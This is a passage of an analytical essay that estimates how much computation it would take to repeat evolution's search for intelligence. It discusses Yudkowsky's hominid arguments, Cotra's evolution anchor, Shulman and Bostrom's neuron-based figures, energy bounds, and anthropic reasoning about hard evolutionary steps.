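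If Kimura's total of 10^8 bits is roughly right, the design information that separates a higher animal from its Cambrian ancestors would fit in 12.5 megabytes. Dividing the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP by that total gives 10^33 FLOP per bit, which makes evolution look extremely wasteful because it counts the computation done by every animal that ever lived against the bits of one lineage. The ratio also doesn't measure how much computation an engineer would need to find the same bit. The total puts a rough limit on how much there is to find, but it reveals almost nothing about how much computation the search takes, since a short design can be very hard to find. The required gain therefore stays at 2 × 10^14.

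### Which stages were difficult

The fossil record gives some evidence about whether later gains in ability were harder to achieve than earlier ones. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He thinks brain size, tools and other remains suggest that ability rose at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. If each improvement had been much harder to achieve than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

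He also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, selection would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain design must have made it worthwhile to put more energy into brains.

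Competition between species is further evidence that returns on intelligence don't fall sharply. When the returns on a trait do fall sharply, the species in second place should catch up while the leader struggles with the next step. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but one species is far ahead in intelligence.

Yudkowsky's last argument uses the fixation formulas. If the advantage from each new mutation had fallen a thousandfold, from 3% to 0.003%, its chance of spreading through the population would have been 0.006%, and the spread would have taken 875,000 generations, longer than the whole period since the split from chimpanzees. The argument works well for single new mutations but less well for traits that thousands of genes each affect slightly. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection on 1,000 genes moved each one only slightly from chance,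 by about 0.09 bits, but together they moved the trait a long way, by 88 bits. Intelligence could have risen like this even if no single change did much. Yudkowsky acknowledges another exception, runaway sexual selection. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in ability can bring a large gain in offspring. Worden thinks that language evolved in much this way, as a display of intelligence.

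The hominid stage adds very little to the running calculation. It lasted about 5 million of more than 500 million years, so if the computation built up evenly over time, a project that stopped at *Australopithecus* would save about 1% of it. The required gain would fall from 2 × 10^14 to 1.98 × 10^14. The true saving is even smaller, because hominids were never more than a tiny fraction of all animals. Stopping early therefore helps only if self-improvement can begin far below the level of an ape.

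### Eighty years and ninety more

On this reading, an engineer who had built something like *Homo erectus* would have very little left to do. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers take eighty years to reach *erectus* and ninety more to reach *sapiens*. Worden estimates that animal brains have evolved over about 100 million generations. The 1.8 million years since *erectus* contain about 72,000 generations of 25 years. If the engineers' effort were proportional to the number of generations, and reaching *erectus* took them eighty years, getting from there to *sapiens* would take about three weeks instead of ninety years.

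Nobody claims that the proportion would hold exactly, but the gap between three weeks and ninety years explains why Yudkowsky says he would be astonished. He also suggests that the second stage might not need engineers. An AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* could still be unusually good at programming, as chess programs are at chess, and fast enough to improve itself the rest of the way.

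Counting generations assumes that selection improved brains by the same amount in each one. Selection may have become much more intense once hominids began to compete mainly by thinking. Yudkowsky considers a thousandfold increase since *Homo erectus*, which would make the last 72,000 generations equivalent to about 72 million earlier ones. For ninety years to be proportionate, the increase would have to be about 1,600-fold.

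Whether selection could have intensified that much depends on how many bits it can add per generation. Worden assumes, for illustration, that the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation over animal history. A 1,600-fold increase would bring that to 160 bits, far above his own limit but below the 600 that Hledík and colleagues' example allows. Selection can't have intensified enough to make the ninety years unsurprising if Worden's limit is right. Under the higher limit it could have, but only in favourable conditions and with many small changes spreading in parallel.

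Human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, which is evidence against the larger figures. Yudkowsky admits that one might have expected intense selection to produce a mostly new organ, but he argues that serial depth limits new organs even under strong selection. On his account, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it would exist whether or not selection had intensified.

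If selection did intensify greatly, an engineer whose project had reached the *erectus* level might still have half the design work to do. The running calculation wouldn't show this, because its computation term counts the activity of nervous systems, which doesn't rise when selection becomes more intense. The last stage would still appear to take almost no work, so anyone who used that term to judge how close a project is to human level would greatly underestimate what remained.

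### Brain size as a poor measure of progress

Brain size measures the resources a species devotes to thinking rather than how well it thinks, yet much of the case for steady progress rests on a graph of brain size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Among people today, brain size correlates at only about 0.3 with IQ, and factors such as childhood nutrition may explain part of that correlation. The width of the birth canal may also have limited brain size, regardless of how useful more intelligence would have been.

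Yudkowsky and Worden disagree about what the extra size did. Yudkowsky thinks that better algorithms explain most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have needed much less time if size had been enough. Worden thinks that the human brain has more circuits but very few new kinds. At his illustrative tenth of a bit per generation, two million years would add about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. (He counts 10,000 generations in that period, which would make each one 200 years long. At 25 years there are 80,000.)

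If Worden is right, a project with a chimpanzee-level design could get most of the way to a human-level one by running a version about four times as large. If Yudkowsky is right, the project also has to find better algorithms, and the fourfold figure doesn't measure how hard that is. He does firmly conclude from the figure that the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't need a hundredfold increase in hardware, even with better algorithms.

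### Culture

People may owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people depend less on individual cleverness than on knowledge built up over many generations. His examples include European explorers who starved because they lacked the knowledge that let local people, with similar brains, live well in the same places.

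Yudkowsky accepts that, in reading the hominid record, any part of human success that comes from writing or larger populations can't also count as a return on better brains. He also gives a case in which culture is a one-time gain. Suppose results depend on how much thinking a population can accumulate. A thousand individuals who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything might still achieve less than a hundred million who pass on 1%. Most of the benefit would then come from starting to pass on any knowledge at all, and an AI couldn't repeat that gain.

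He replies that chimpanzees with perfect communication would probably still never learn linear algebra, so culture and intelligence have to work together. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly everything it can from sharing knowledge, since people can't copy skills directly from one brain to another and AIs might be able to. Printing supports this doubt, because it seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, long after people first learned to share knowledge. None of this shows how to divide the credit between brains and culture, and he concedes that growth records alone can hardly settle the question.

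If Henrich is right, an estimate should give more weight to the accumulated knowledge that evolution's search leaves out. His argument also means that a small change in brain design could have greatly increased what people achieved. A project therefore can't infer from the size of human achievements that the next step in its search for better algorithms will bring equally large rewards.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzee evolution mostly did not select for the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. When these abilities began to matter for fitness, hominids improved quickly at skills that selection had barely acted on before. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they have less reason to expect a similar jump.

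If he is right, the few million years between apes and people are a poor guide to how much engineering it would take to close the same gap, whether in three weeks or ninety years. Much of evolution's computation also went into animals under little selection for the abilities a seed AI needs. That is a reason to lower f or to expect a larger gain from a better-aimed search, but we can't estimate the size of either change from the hominid record.

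## Pricing evolution's search in computation

The hominid record suggests that much of evolution's computation did little to produce intelligence, but it can't show how much of the total an engineer could avoid. Estimating that share requires first estimating the total, which depends on what one counts, when the count begins and how much computation each unit stands for. Published estimates range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, mostly because they make these choices differently.

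### Organisms or neurons

Organisms are the obvious unit to count, because each one tests a design. As Shulman and Bostrom note, Baum used his very rough estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 organisms to argue that evolution can't have succeeded by brute force. Even 10^40 trials would cover almost none of the possibilities, since a piece of DNA only 70 letters long has about 10^42 possible sequences.

A count of organisms is hard to convert into an amount of computation, because Baum's range spans ten orders of magnitude and a bacterium counts as much as an ape. Roughly 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. Most of the organisms counted are therefore microbes, and the number alive now exceeds the low end of Baum's range.

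Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, has to produce variants and test them, and the testing usually takes most of the computation. To test how intelligent an animal is, the program would have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts, so the computation needed depends on how many neurons there are to simulate.

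Counting only neurons also limits the estimate to the last billion years, because nervous systems are younger than that. Starting the count 600 million years ago rather than a billion changes the total by less than a factor of two. Starting much earlier would change it far more, because the count would have to include microbes. If each of 5 × 10^30 microbes counted for one FLOP per second over three billion years, they would add about 5 × 10^47 FLOP. The figure of one FLOP per second is only an illustration, but any figure near it would make the animals' share of the total negligible.

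### Recomputing Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. This estimate is deliberately high. Honeybees have almost 10^6 neurons and ants about 250,000, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans add little to the total, since the whole species had fewer than 10^18 neurons before farming.

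The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom also suppose that the computer must get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it has to run 10^9 times faster than life did:

**Speed required = 10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9**

Multiplying the speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed required (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
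|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many separate compartments, dearest case | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the required speed as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but only the upper end agrees with their inputs. The least demanding neuron models they mention need three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple model's 1,000 FLOP/s. That is 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a required speed of 10^34 FLOP/s. A speed of 10^31 would imply 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, a figure one would get by subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice.

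Another passage in their paper fits the higher figure better. They write that even a century of continued growth in computing power would not close the gap between the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s and their range. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about 15 orders, which would raise 10^16 almost exactly to 10^31. If the range starts at 10^34, their claim holds for the whole range.

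The stated low end converts to about 3 × 10^38 FLOP in total, but the recomputed low end is 3 × 10^41. The correction raises the required gain from 6 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^14, slightly more than the first pass gave.

The formula for the required gain uses total computation, but it is easy to put in one of these speeds by mistake. The speeds also depend on the arbitrary deadline of one year. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total.

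### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor is one of its six starting points. Cotra gave it a weight of 10% and treated it in less detail than the anchors based on neural networks, whose median estimates lie between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP.

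Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation in full. It has three factors:

**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

For the time, Cotra uses how long nervous systems have existed, which is about 600 million years. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down. The animals are nematodes, which are tiny worms. She estimates that there are between 10^20 and 10^22 of them and assumes that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s.

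She chose nematodes because animals with tiny nervous systems are so numerous. All the nematodes alive together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history, so the average over the whole history depends mainly on small animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the world's nematodes perform in about two seconds.

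The number 10^25 appears in both derivations, but Shulman and Bostrom use it for neurons and Cotra for FLOP/s. A nematode of the best-known species has about 300 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP/s per animal is roughly 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s, thirty times Cotra's figure. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately used a high neuron count, so the true difference is probably smaller, but insects may well have done as much computation as nematodes.

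Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, describes animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. The insect figures make that doubtful. The post also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, when Cotra's figure is 10^41. Using the wrong exponent in the running calculation would give a required gain of 2 × 10^18 instead of 2 × 10^14.

Baum's count provides a rough check on the anchor. A nematode that lives for a month performs about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP is enough for about 4 × 10^30 such lives, which is near the bottom of his range. If the true number of animals were near the top, the anchor would be far too low, but most of the organisms in a count that large would have to be microbes.

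### The price of a world to live in

Sempere objected to leaving out the animals' surroundings because nobody can compute how a neuron behaves without also computing what stimulates it. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. He was unsure how detailed the animals' simulated world would need to be.

He gave two examples of how much computation simulating a world might take. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a British supercomputer built to predict the weather performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt's review of criticisms, estimates that running Minecraft for the whole of evolutionary history would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Running an older atmospheric model instead would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals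 are so far below 10^41 FLOP that the review leaves the anchor unchanged.

That conclusion is premature because the estimate covers only one copy of the game, which can't provide surroundings for 10^21 animals. If every nematode needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^11 × 10^21 × 10^16, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and simulating the brains would be a trivial part of the computation.

Kokotajlo took a position between these extremes, replying that a fairly detailed world would fit within the same total. He allowed 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the world, which is 40% of what the brains use and would hardly change the estimate. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets about 10^10 FLOP/s. A ten-metre square gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a high-end graphics card provides.

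A graphics card can produce quite convincing surroundings for one or two large animals, but each of those squares also contains about 200 million nematodes. Sharing the computation among them leaves about 5,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings, half as much as for its brain. Kokotajlo accepted that giving every worm a graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude to the computation, but he doubted that the worms mattered enough to need one.

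He may be right, but then it is inconsistent to count every worm's brain and almost none of its surroundings. The worms account for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP. If they matter so little that their surroundings can be crude, engineers could probably leave out most of their brains too, which should lower the total. If the worms' evolution was essential, their surroundings probably were as well.

Shulman and Bostrom offer a better reason to expect that the environment would take little computation. A test of an animal's abilities could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural life, and AI programs often learn in very abstract settings, such as simple games or symbolic mathematics. But an engineer who relies on these shortcuts is no longer copying evolution, which happened in a physically realistic world that nobody had to simulate. Evolution's success doesn't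 show that a much simpler world would have been enough. The environment may need little computation, but anyone who counts it as zero can't also claim that evolution's record guarantees the result.

At the other extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. He multiplied 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. Assuming one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, he got 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that real molecular simulation takes much more than one FLOP per atom per second. They also doubt that every atom in a person mattered to the evolution of intelligence, which is a good reason not to use the figure at all.

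Sempere reports a useful way to judge such corrections from a conversation with Misha Yagudin. An environment that adds 10% to the computation for the brains is within the estimate's precision. One that needs ten times as much computation as the brains makes the estimate wrong, and one that needs 10^10 times as much is a "disaster" for it. The proposals above span all three cases, and no experiment has narrowed them down.

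### Bounds from energy

Ege Erdil estimated how much computation the Earth's energy supply could support, which avoids having to count animals. He used Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. This minimum is proportional to temperature, and at 3 degrees above absolute zero it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy supply of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year could therefore power about 10^47 bit erasures a year.

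Ahuja and Schmidt describe the reductions he then made:

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3 | 2 |
| Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2–3 |
| Real physical systems use much more than the minimum energy | 4–5 |
| Most of the energy does not go into evolution | 2–3 |

Together they cut the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

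This figure is less firm than its basis in physics suggests. The energy supply and the minimum energy per bit are well known, but correcting only for temperature gives a limit of about 10^54 bit erasures. The other nine orders of magnitude come from Erdil's judgement about how living things use energy. The calculation also limits the computation that could have taken place on Earth, not the computation an engineer would need to imitate it. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

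Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow the estimate by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of the human body or brain. They reasoned that an average joule arriving on Earth supports less computation than a joule used by either. Their upper bounds were 1.67 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6.07 × 10^40 using the brain's, with best guesses of 1.79 × 10^37 and 8.67 × 10^37. The new value they suggested for the evolution anchor, 1.79 × 10^40, has the digits of their best guess for the body but the exponent of their upper bounds.

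A more serious problem is that their method gives a total more than six orders of magnitude above their bound. A person uses about 100 watts. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the total should be about 4 × 10^46 FLOP.

One year's energy would give 4 × 10^37 FLOP at the body's efficiency and 2 × 10^38 at the brain's, which uses about 20 watts. Each is a little over twice Ahuja and Schmidt's corresponding best guess, so they may have left out the factor of a billion years. They posted the work as a draft they had not fully checked, and it isn't a good reason to lower C below 10^41.

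The rate for the human brain is also very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a report by Joe Carlsmith in which estimates range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Any conversion from a person's energy use to FLOP is therefore uncertain by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

### What engineers can leave out

Shulman and Bostrom list many ways natural selection was inefficient as a search for intelligence, but not all of them are reasons to lower f, the fraction of C that engineers must repeat. C already excludes some of the waste, and a better search method would avoid more of it.

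| Source of waste | Where to count the saving |
|---|---|
| Evolving the cell's energy supply | Nowhere, because C begins with neurons |
| Selection for immunity and other traits unrelated to intelligence | f |
| Animals outside the human line of descent | f, with an allowance in n |
| Repeating mutations that reliably kill | Better search |
| Ignoring similarities between mutations | Better search |
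| Survival and breeding that depend partly on chance | Better search |
| Getting stuck where no small change helps | Better search |

Leaving out selection for other traits may save a fairly modest amount of computation. Worden's illustrative rate of evolution for the brain is about a tenth of his limit for all traits. If engineers could direct all the selection at the brain, they would need about a tenth as many generations, so f would be 0.1. The saving would include selection for immune defence, where hosts and parasites keep evolving against each other without either necessarily becoming more intelligent.

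Leaving out most of the animals could reduce the computation much more. Suppose engineers replayed only the line of descent that led to people, with a million animals alive at a time. Even if all of them had human brains performing 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, the total would be only 10^37 FLOP. Most of our ancestors had far smaller brains, so the true total would be lower, but probably not far below 10^35. A million human-sized brains would use about 1.6 × 10^35 FLOP in the last five million years alone. On these figures, f lies between 10^-6 and 10^-4.

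This saving depends on hindsight. An engineer watching the first animals with neurons would not know which would have human descendants, and so would have to keep many lines going. Other animals were also part of our ancestors' environment, as predators, prey and competitors. If the unsuccessful lines are removed from C, n, the number of histories needed for each success, has to allow for them, because otherwise the calculation assumes that the engineer picks the right line first.

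Avoiding repeated lethal mutations would reduce C only slightly, because C counts only nervous activity and many of these mutations kill an embryo before it has a working brain. It would reduce a count of organisms by a larger percentage, so a percentage calculated under one way of counting can't be applied to another.

Chance wastes more computation. A mutation with a 3% advantage has to arise about 17 times before it spreads, so a test that detected the advantage the first time would avoid about 16 of those attempts, saving a little over one order of magnitude. At an advantage of 0.1%, the mutation has to arise about 500 times, so the saving could approach three orders. But smaller advantages are also harder to measure, and a reliable test would need more trials for each candidate.

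### Why nobody has a firm figure for the saving

Shulman and Bostrom's figures of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude illustrate how little anyone knows, and are not a calculated range. A lack of careful work is not the only reason for the uncertainty.

A large part of the problem is how population size affects the speed of evolution. If progress depends mainly on waiting for rare mutations, a tenth as many animals will take about ten times as long to find each one, so a smaller population saves no computation. If useful mutations are common and the delay comes from spreading them, a tenth as many animals will take the same time or slightly less per mutation, and engineers can cut the computation almost tenfold. Nobody knows which of these was true for most of the history of brains. With 10^21 animals in the calculation, the answer could change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

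The savings also overlap, because a direct test of problem-solving would remove both the effects of chance and the selection for immunity. Multiplying separate estimates for the two would therefore count part of the saving twice. Nobody has rerun the evolution of human intelligence on a computer, so there is no second case to compare with the computation nature used.

A reduction in compute also means little without the total it applies to. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the most demanding neuron simulation, at 4 × 10^51 FLOP, leaves 4 × 10^26, close to the budget in the running calculation. Taking them off Cotra's 10^41 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which the K computer could perform in one second. Few people would believe that this is enough to find a human-level design. Anyone who applies a large reduction from Shulman and Bostrom should therefore check whether the total already assumes that neurons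 and the environment take little compute to simulate.

Their examples already include the waste that a better search method would avoid, so anyone who cites them to set f to 10^-10 can't count the same ten orders of magnitude again as a reduction from clever engineering.

### The revised calculation

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is still usable as a value for C, but it is closer to the low end of the estimates than to the middle. It is a third of the recomputed low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Shulman and Bostrom's simple neuron model gives 3 × 10^44 FLOP and Erdil's energy calculation gives 10^45, so 10^45 is a reasonable high value. Their agreement is only weak support for that value, because each estimate could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

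For f, the safe value is still 1. A value of 10^-5 is a plausible low case, since it lies within the range for replaying one line of descent, whether or not one also takes off a factor of ten for selection on other traits. With n still at 1 and the budget at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the results are:

| Case | C (FLOP) | f | Required gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^41 | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Middle | 10^41 | 1 | 2 × 10^14 |
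| High | 10^45 | 1 | 2 × 10^18 |

The low case is the least reliable, because it leaves out nearly all of evolution's failures and still assumes that one history is enough. The required gain could also exceed the high case. If every nematode needed its own copy of Minecraft, the gain would be 10^22, and with the most detailed neurons it would be 8 × 10^24. The running calculation still uses 2 × 10^14 as its middle value, uncertain by at least four orders of magnitude in either direction.

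## Correcting for the chance that evolution was lucky

Every required gain so far assumes that n is 1, meaning that one Earth-like history is enough to produce human-level intelligence. Evolution's success in the one such history we know of doesn't show this, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, and they would see the same thing if it had failed on a trillion others.

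Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme cases. In the first, human-level intelligence is not hard to evolve, so most planets with life produce it. In the second, no smooth path of small improvements leads to it, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. In both cases, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how likely it was.

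The effect doesn't apply to every trait. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. People could have existed on a planet without sonar, so finding it here is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If one theory gives sonar to 1% of planets and another gives it to 90%, the discovery favours the second theory by 90 to 1. Finding intelligence doesn't favour either of the two extreme cases in this way.

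### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

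Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten.

With SSA, you start by treating heads and tails as equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. The room number favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 100/101. With SIA, you start by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number cancels this out, so the probability of heads is one half.

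Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the odds between the easy and hard cases, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved in either case. SIA favours the easy case by 10^1000 to 1, because the easy case contains that many times more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, the combined odds would still favour the easy case by 10^976 to 1.

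SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because only observers in our own situation count. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old. Shulman and Bostrom add that if advanced civilizations can simulate vast numbers of people with experiences like ours, the number of such people depends mostly on how much material for computing civilizations control. Once civilizations are common enough to control most of it, additional civilizations add few such people. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

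Many people find SIA's other consequences hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe full of observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) object in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that SIA would also favour a bizarre theory in which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". Since neither rule is settled, an estimate needs a value of n for each.

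### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Under SSA, the most useful evidence comes from traits that evolved outside our own line of descent, because human existence didn't require them. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Corvids (crows and ravens) split from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

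A second instance of an evolutionary transition is strong evidence that the transition isn't extremely rare. In the model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, a transition with expected waiting time β has a 1 − e^(−τ/β) chance of happening again within time τ. If octopus-level intelligence had an expected waiting time of 560 billion years, the chance of it evolving a second time within 560 million years would be only 0.1%.

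This evidence has gaps. Octopus or crow brains may work in ways that natural selection couldn't extend to human level. The ancestor they share with people may also have been lucky. Nervous systems like that ancestor's evolved only once, and it may have had some inconspicuous feature that made large brains possible later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy but all use opsins, a family of proteins the common ancestor already had.

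There is also no second example of human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve, because people drove many species extinct and occupied the niche that another tool-using species would have needed. Shulman is left with three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from animals like these, the final steps to it also depended on luck, or the ancestral worm had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend.

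### Why hard steps look equally spaced

The dates of evolutionary transitions provide separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve is within a small factor of the time the Earth stays habitable. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have appeared earlier in the Earth's history. If it usually takes far longer, only a few lucky planets ever produce it, and they tend to do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each expected to take longer than the time available.

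Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, compared such steps to locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks have expected picking times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear about the attempt only if all five locks are opened in time. In one successful attempt, the locks take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You could probably identify the two easiest locks from these times, but the other three take about equally long, even though the hardest is a hundred times as hard as the easiest of the three.

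If a very hard lock opens within an hour, it is about equally likely to have opened at any moment in that hour. Greater difficulty lowers the chance at every moment by the same factor, so it doesn't make a late opening more likely than an early one. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, two locks have expected times of 20 and 200 hours, and both must open within two hours. The chance that the first takes between 1.0 and 1.1 hours and the second between 0.4 and 0.5 is roughly (0.1/20) × (0.1/200), or 2.5 in a million. Swapping the two durations gives the same product, so the times in successful attempts don't show which lock was harder.

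The same reasoning works for n_h hard steps with expected waiting times T1, T2 and so on:

**Chance of finishing all the steps by time t ≈ t^n_h / (n_h! × T1 × T2 × …)**

The waiting times for the hard steps affect how many planets succeed, but they cancel when successful planets are compared with each other. If planets stay habitable for a time L, the share of successful planets that finish by time t is (t/L)^n_h, where n_h is the number of hard steps, as distinct from n, the number of histories. The average gap between steps and the average time left after the last step are both L/(n_h + 1).

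If the Earth has had 4.4 billion habitable years and has 1.1 billion left, a fifth of its habitable time remains, which fits four hard steps best. With seven steps, 0.8^7 or 21% of successful planets would finish this early. With twenty the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is 2 in 10 billion. The timing therefore rules out hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom head their discussion "fewer than eight", but that limit is too strict, because a result with a 21% chance is not surprising. Carter first estimated one or two steps, when astronomers expected the Earth to remain habitable for much longer, and raised this to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

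### Between mouse and human

Human ancestors were at roughly the level of a mouse about 50 million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence. The average gap between steps would be 880 million years, and the chance that the last gap was under 50 million years would be about 4.5%. The chance that it was under 6 million years, the time since the split from chimpanzees, would be 0.5%. Yudkowsky calls a hard step after the mouse level "improbable, though not quite impossible", and concludes that natural selection had "smooth sailing" from chimpanzees to people.

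That conclusion holds for a hard step that could begin only once mouse-like or chimpanzee-like animals existed, but not for a breakthrough that any animal with a brain had a tiny chance of making. Such a breakthrough could have been possible for 600 million years, and the chance of a last gap that short is 44%. It would still look recent, because observers appear soon after the last hard step, whenever it happens. This is why Shulman and Bostrom allow one hard step since the chimpanzee split but not two. The close resemblance between human and chimpanzee brains and the steady growth of hominid brains are better evidence against a recent breakthrough.

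Catastrophes could also weaken the timing argument. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step. If these hit complex life harder than simple life, hard steps cluster towards the present, and a short last gap is less surprising.

### Rare intelligence or a slow planet

Carter's followers usually assume that the steps were hard and estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would typically take. They first treated every order of magnitude from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years as equally likely, then updated on the fossil dates. To correct for selection, they divided the probability of those dates by the probability that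 all the transitions finish while the Earth is habitable.

For very slow transitions, the waiting times cancel in this division, just as they did for the locks. Fossil dates can therefore be evidence against fast transitions, but they can't distinguish slow transitions from far slower ones. With all four transitions, the analysis gives a 0.03% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence, and an 89% probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24.

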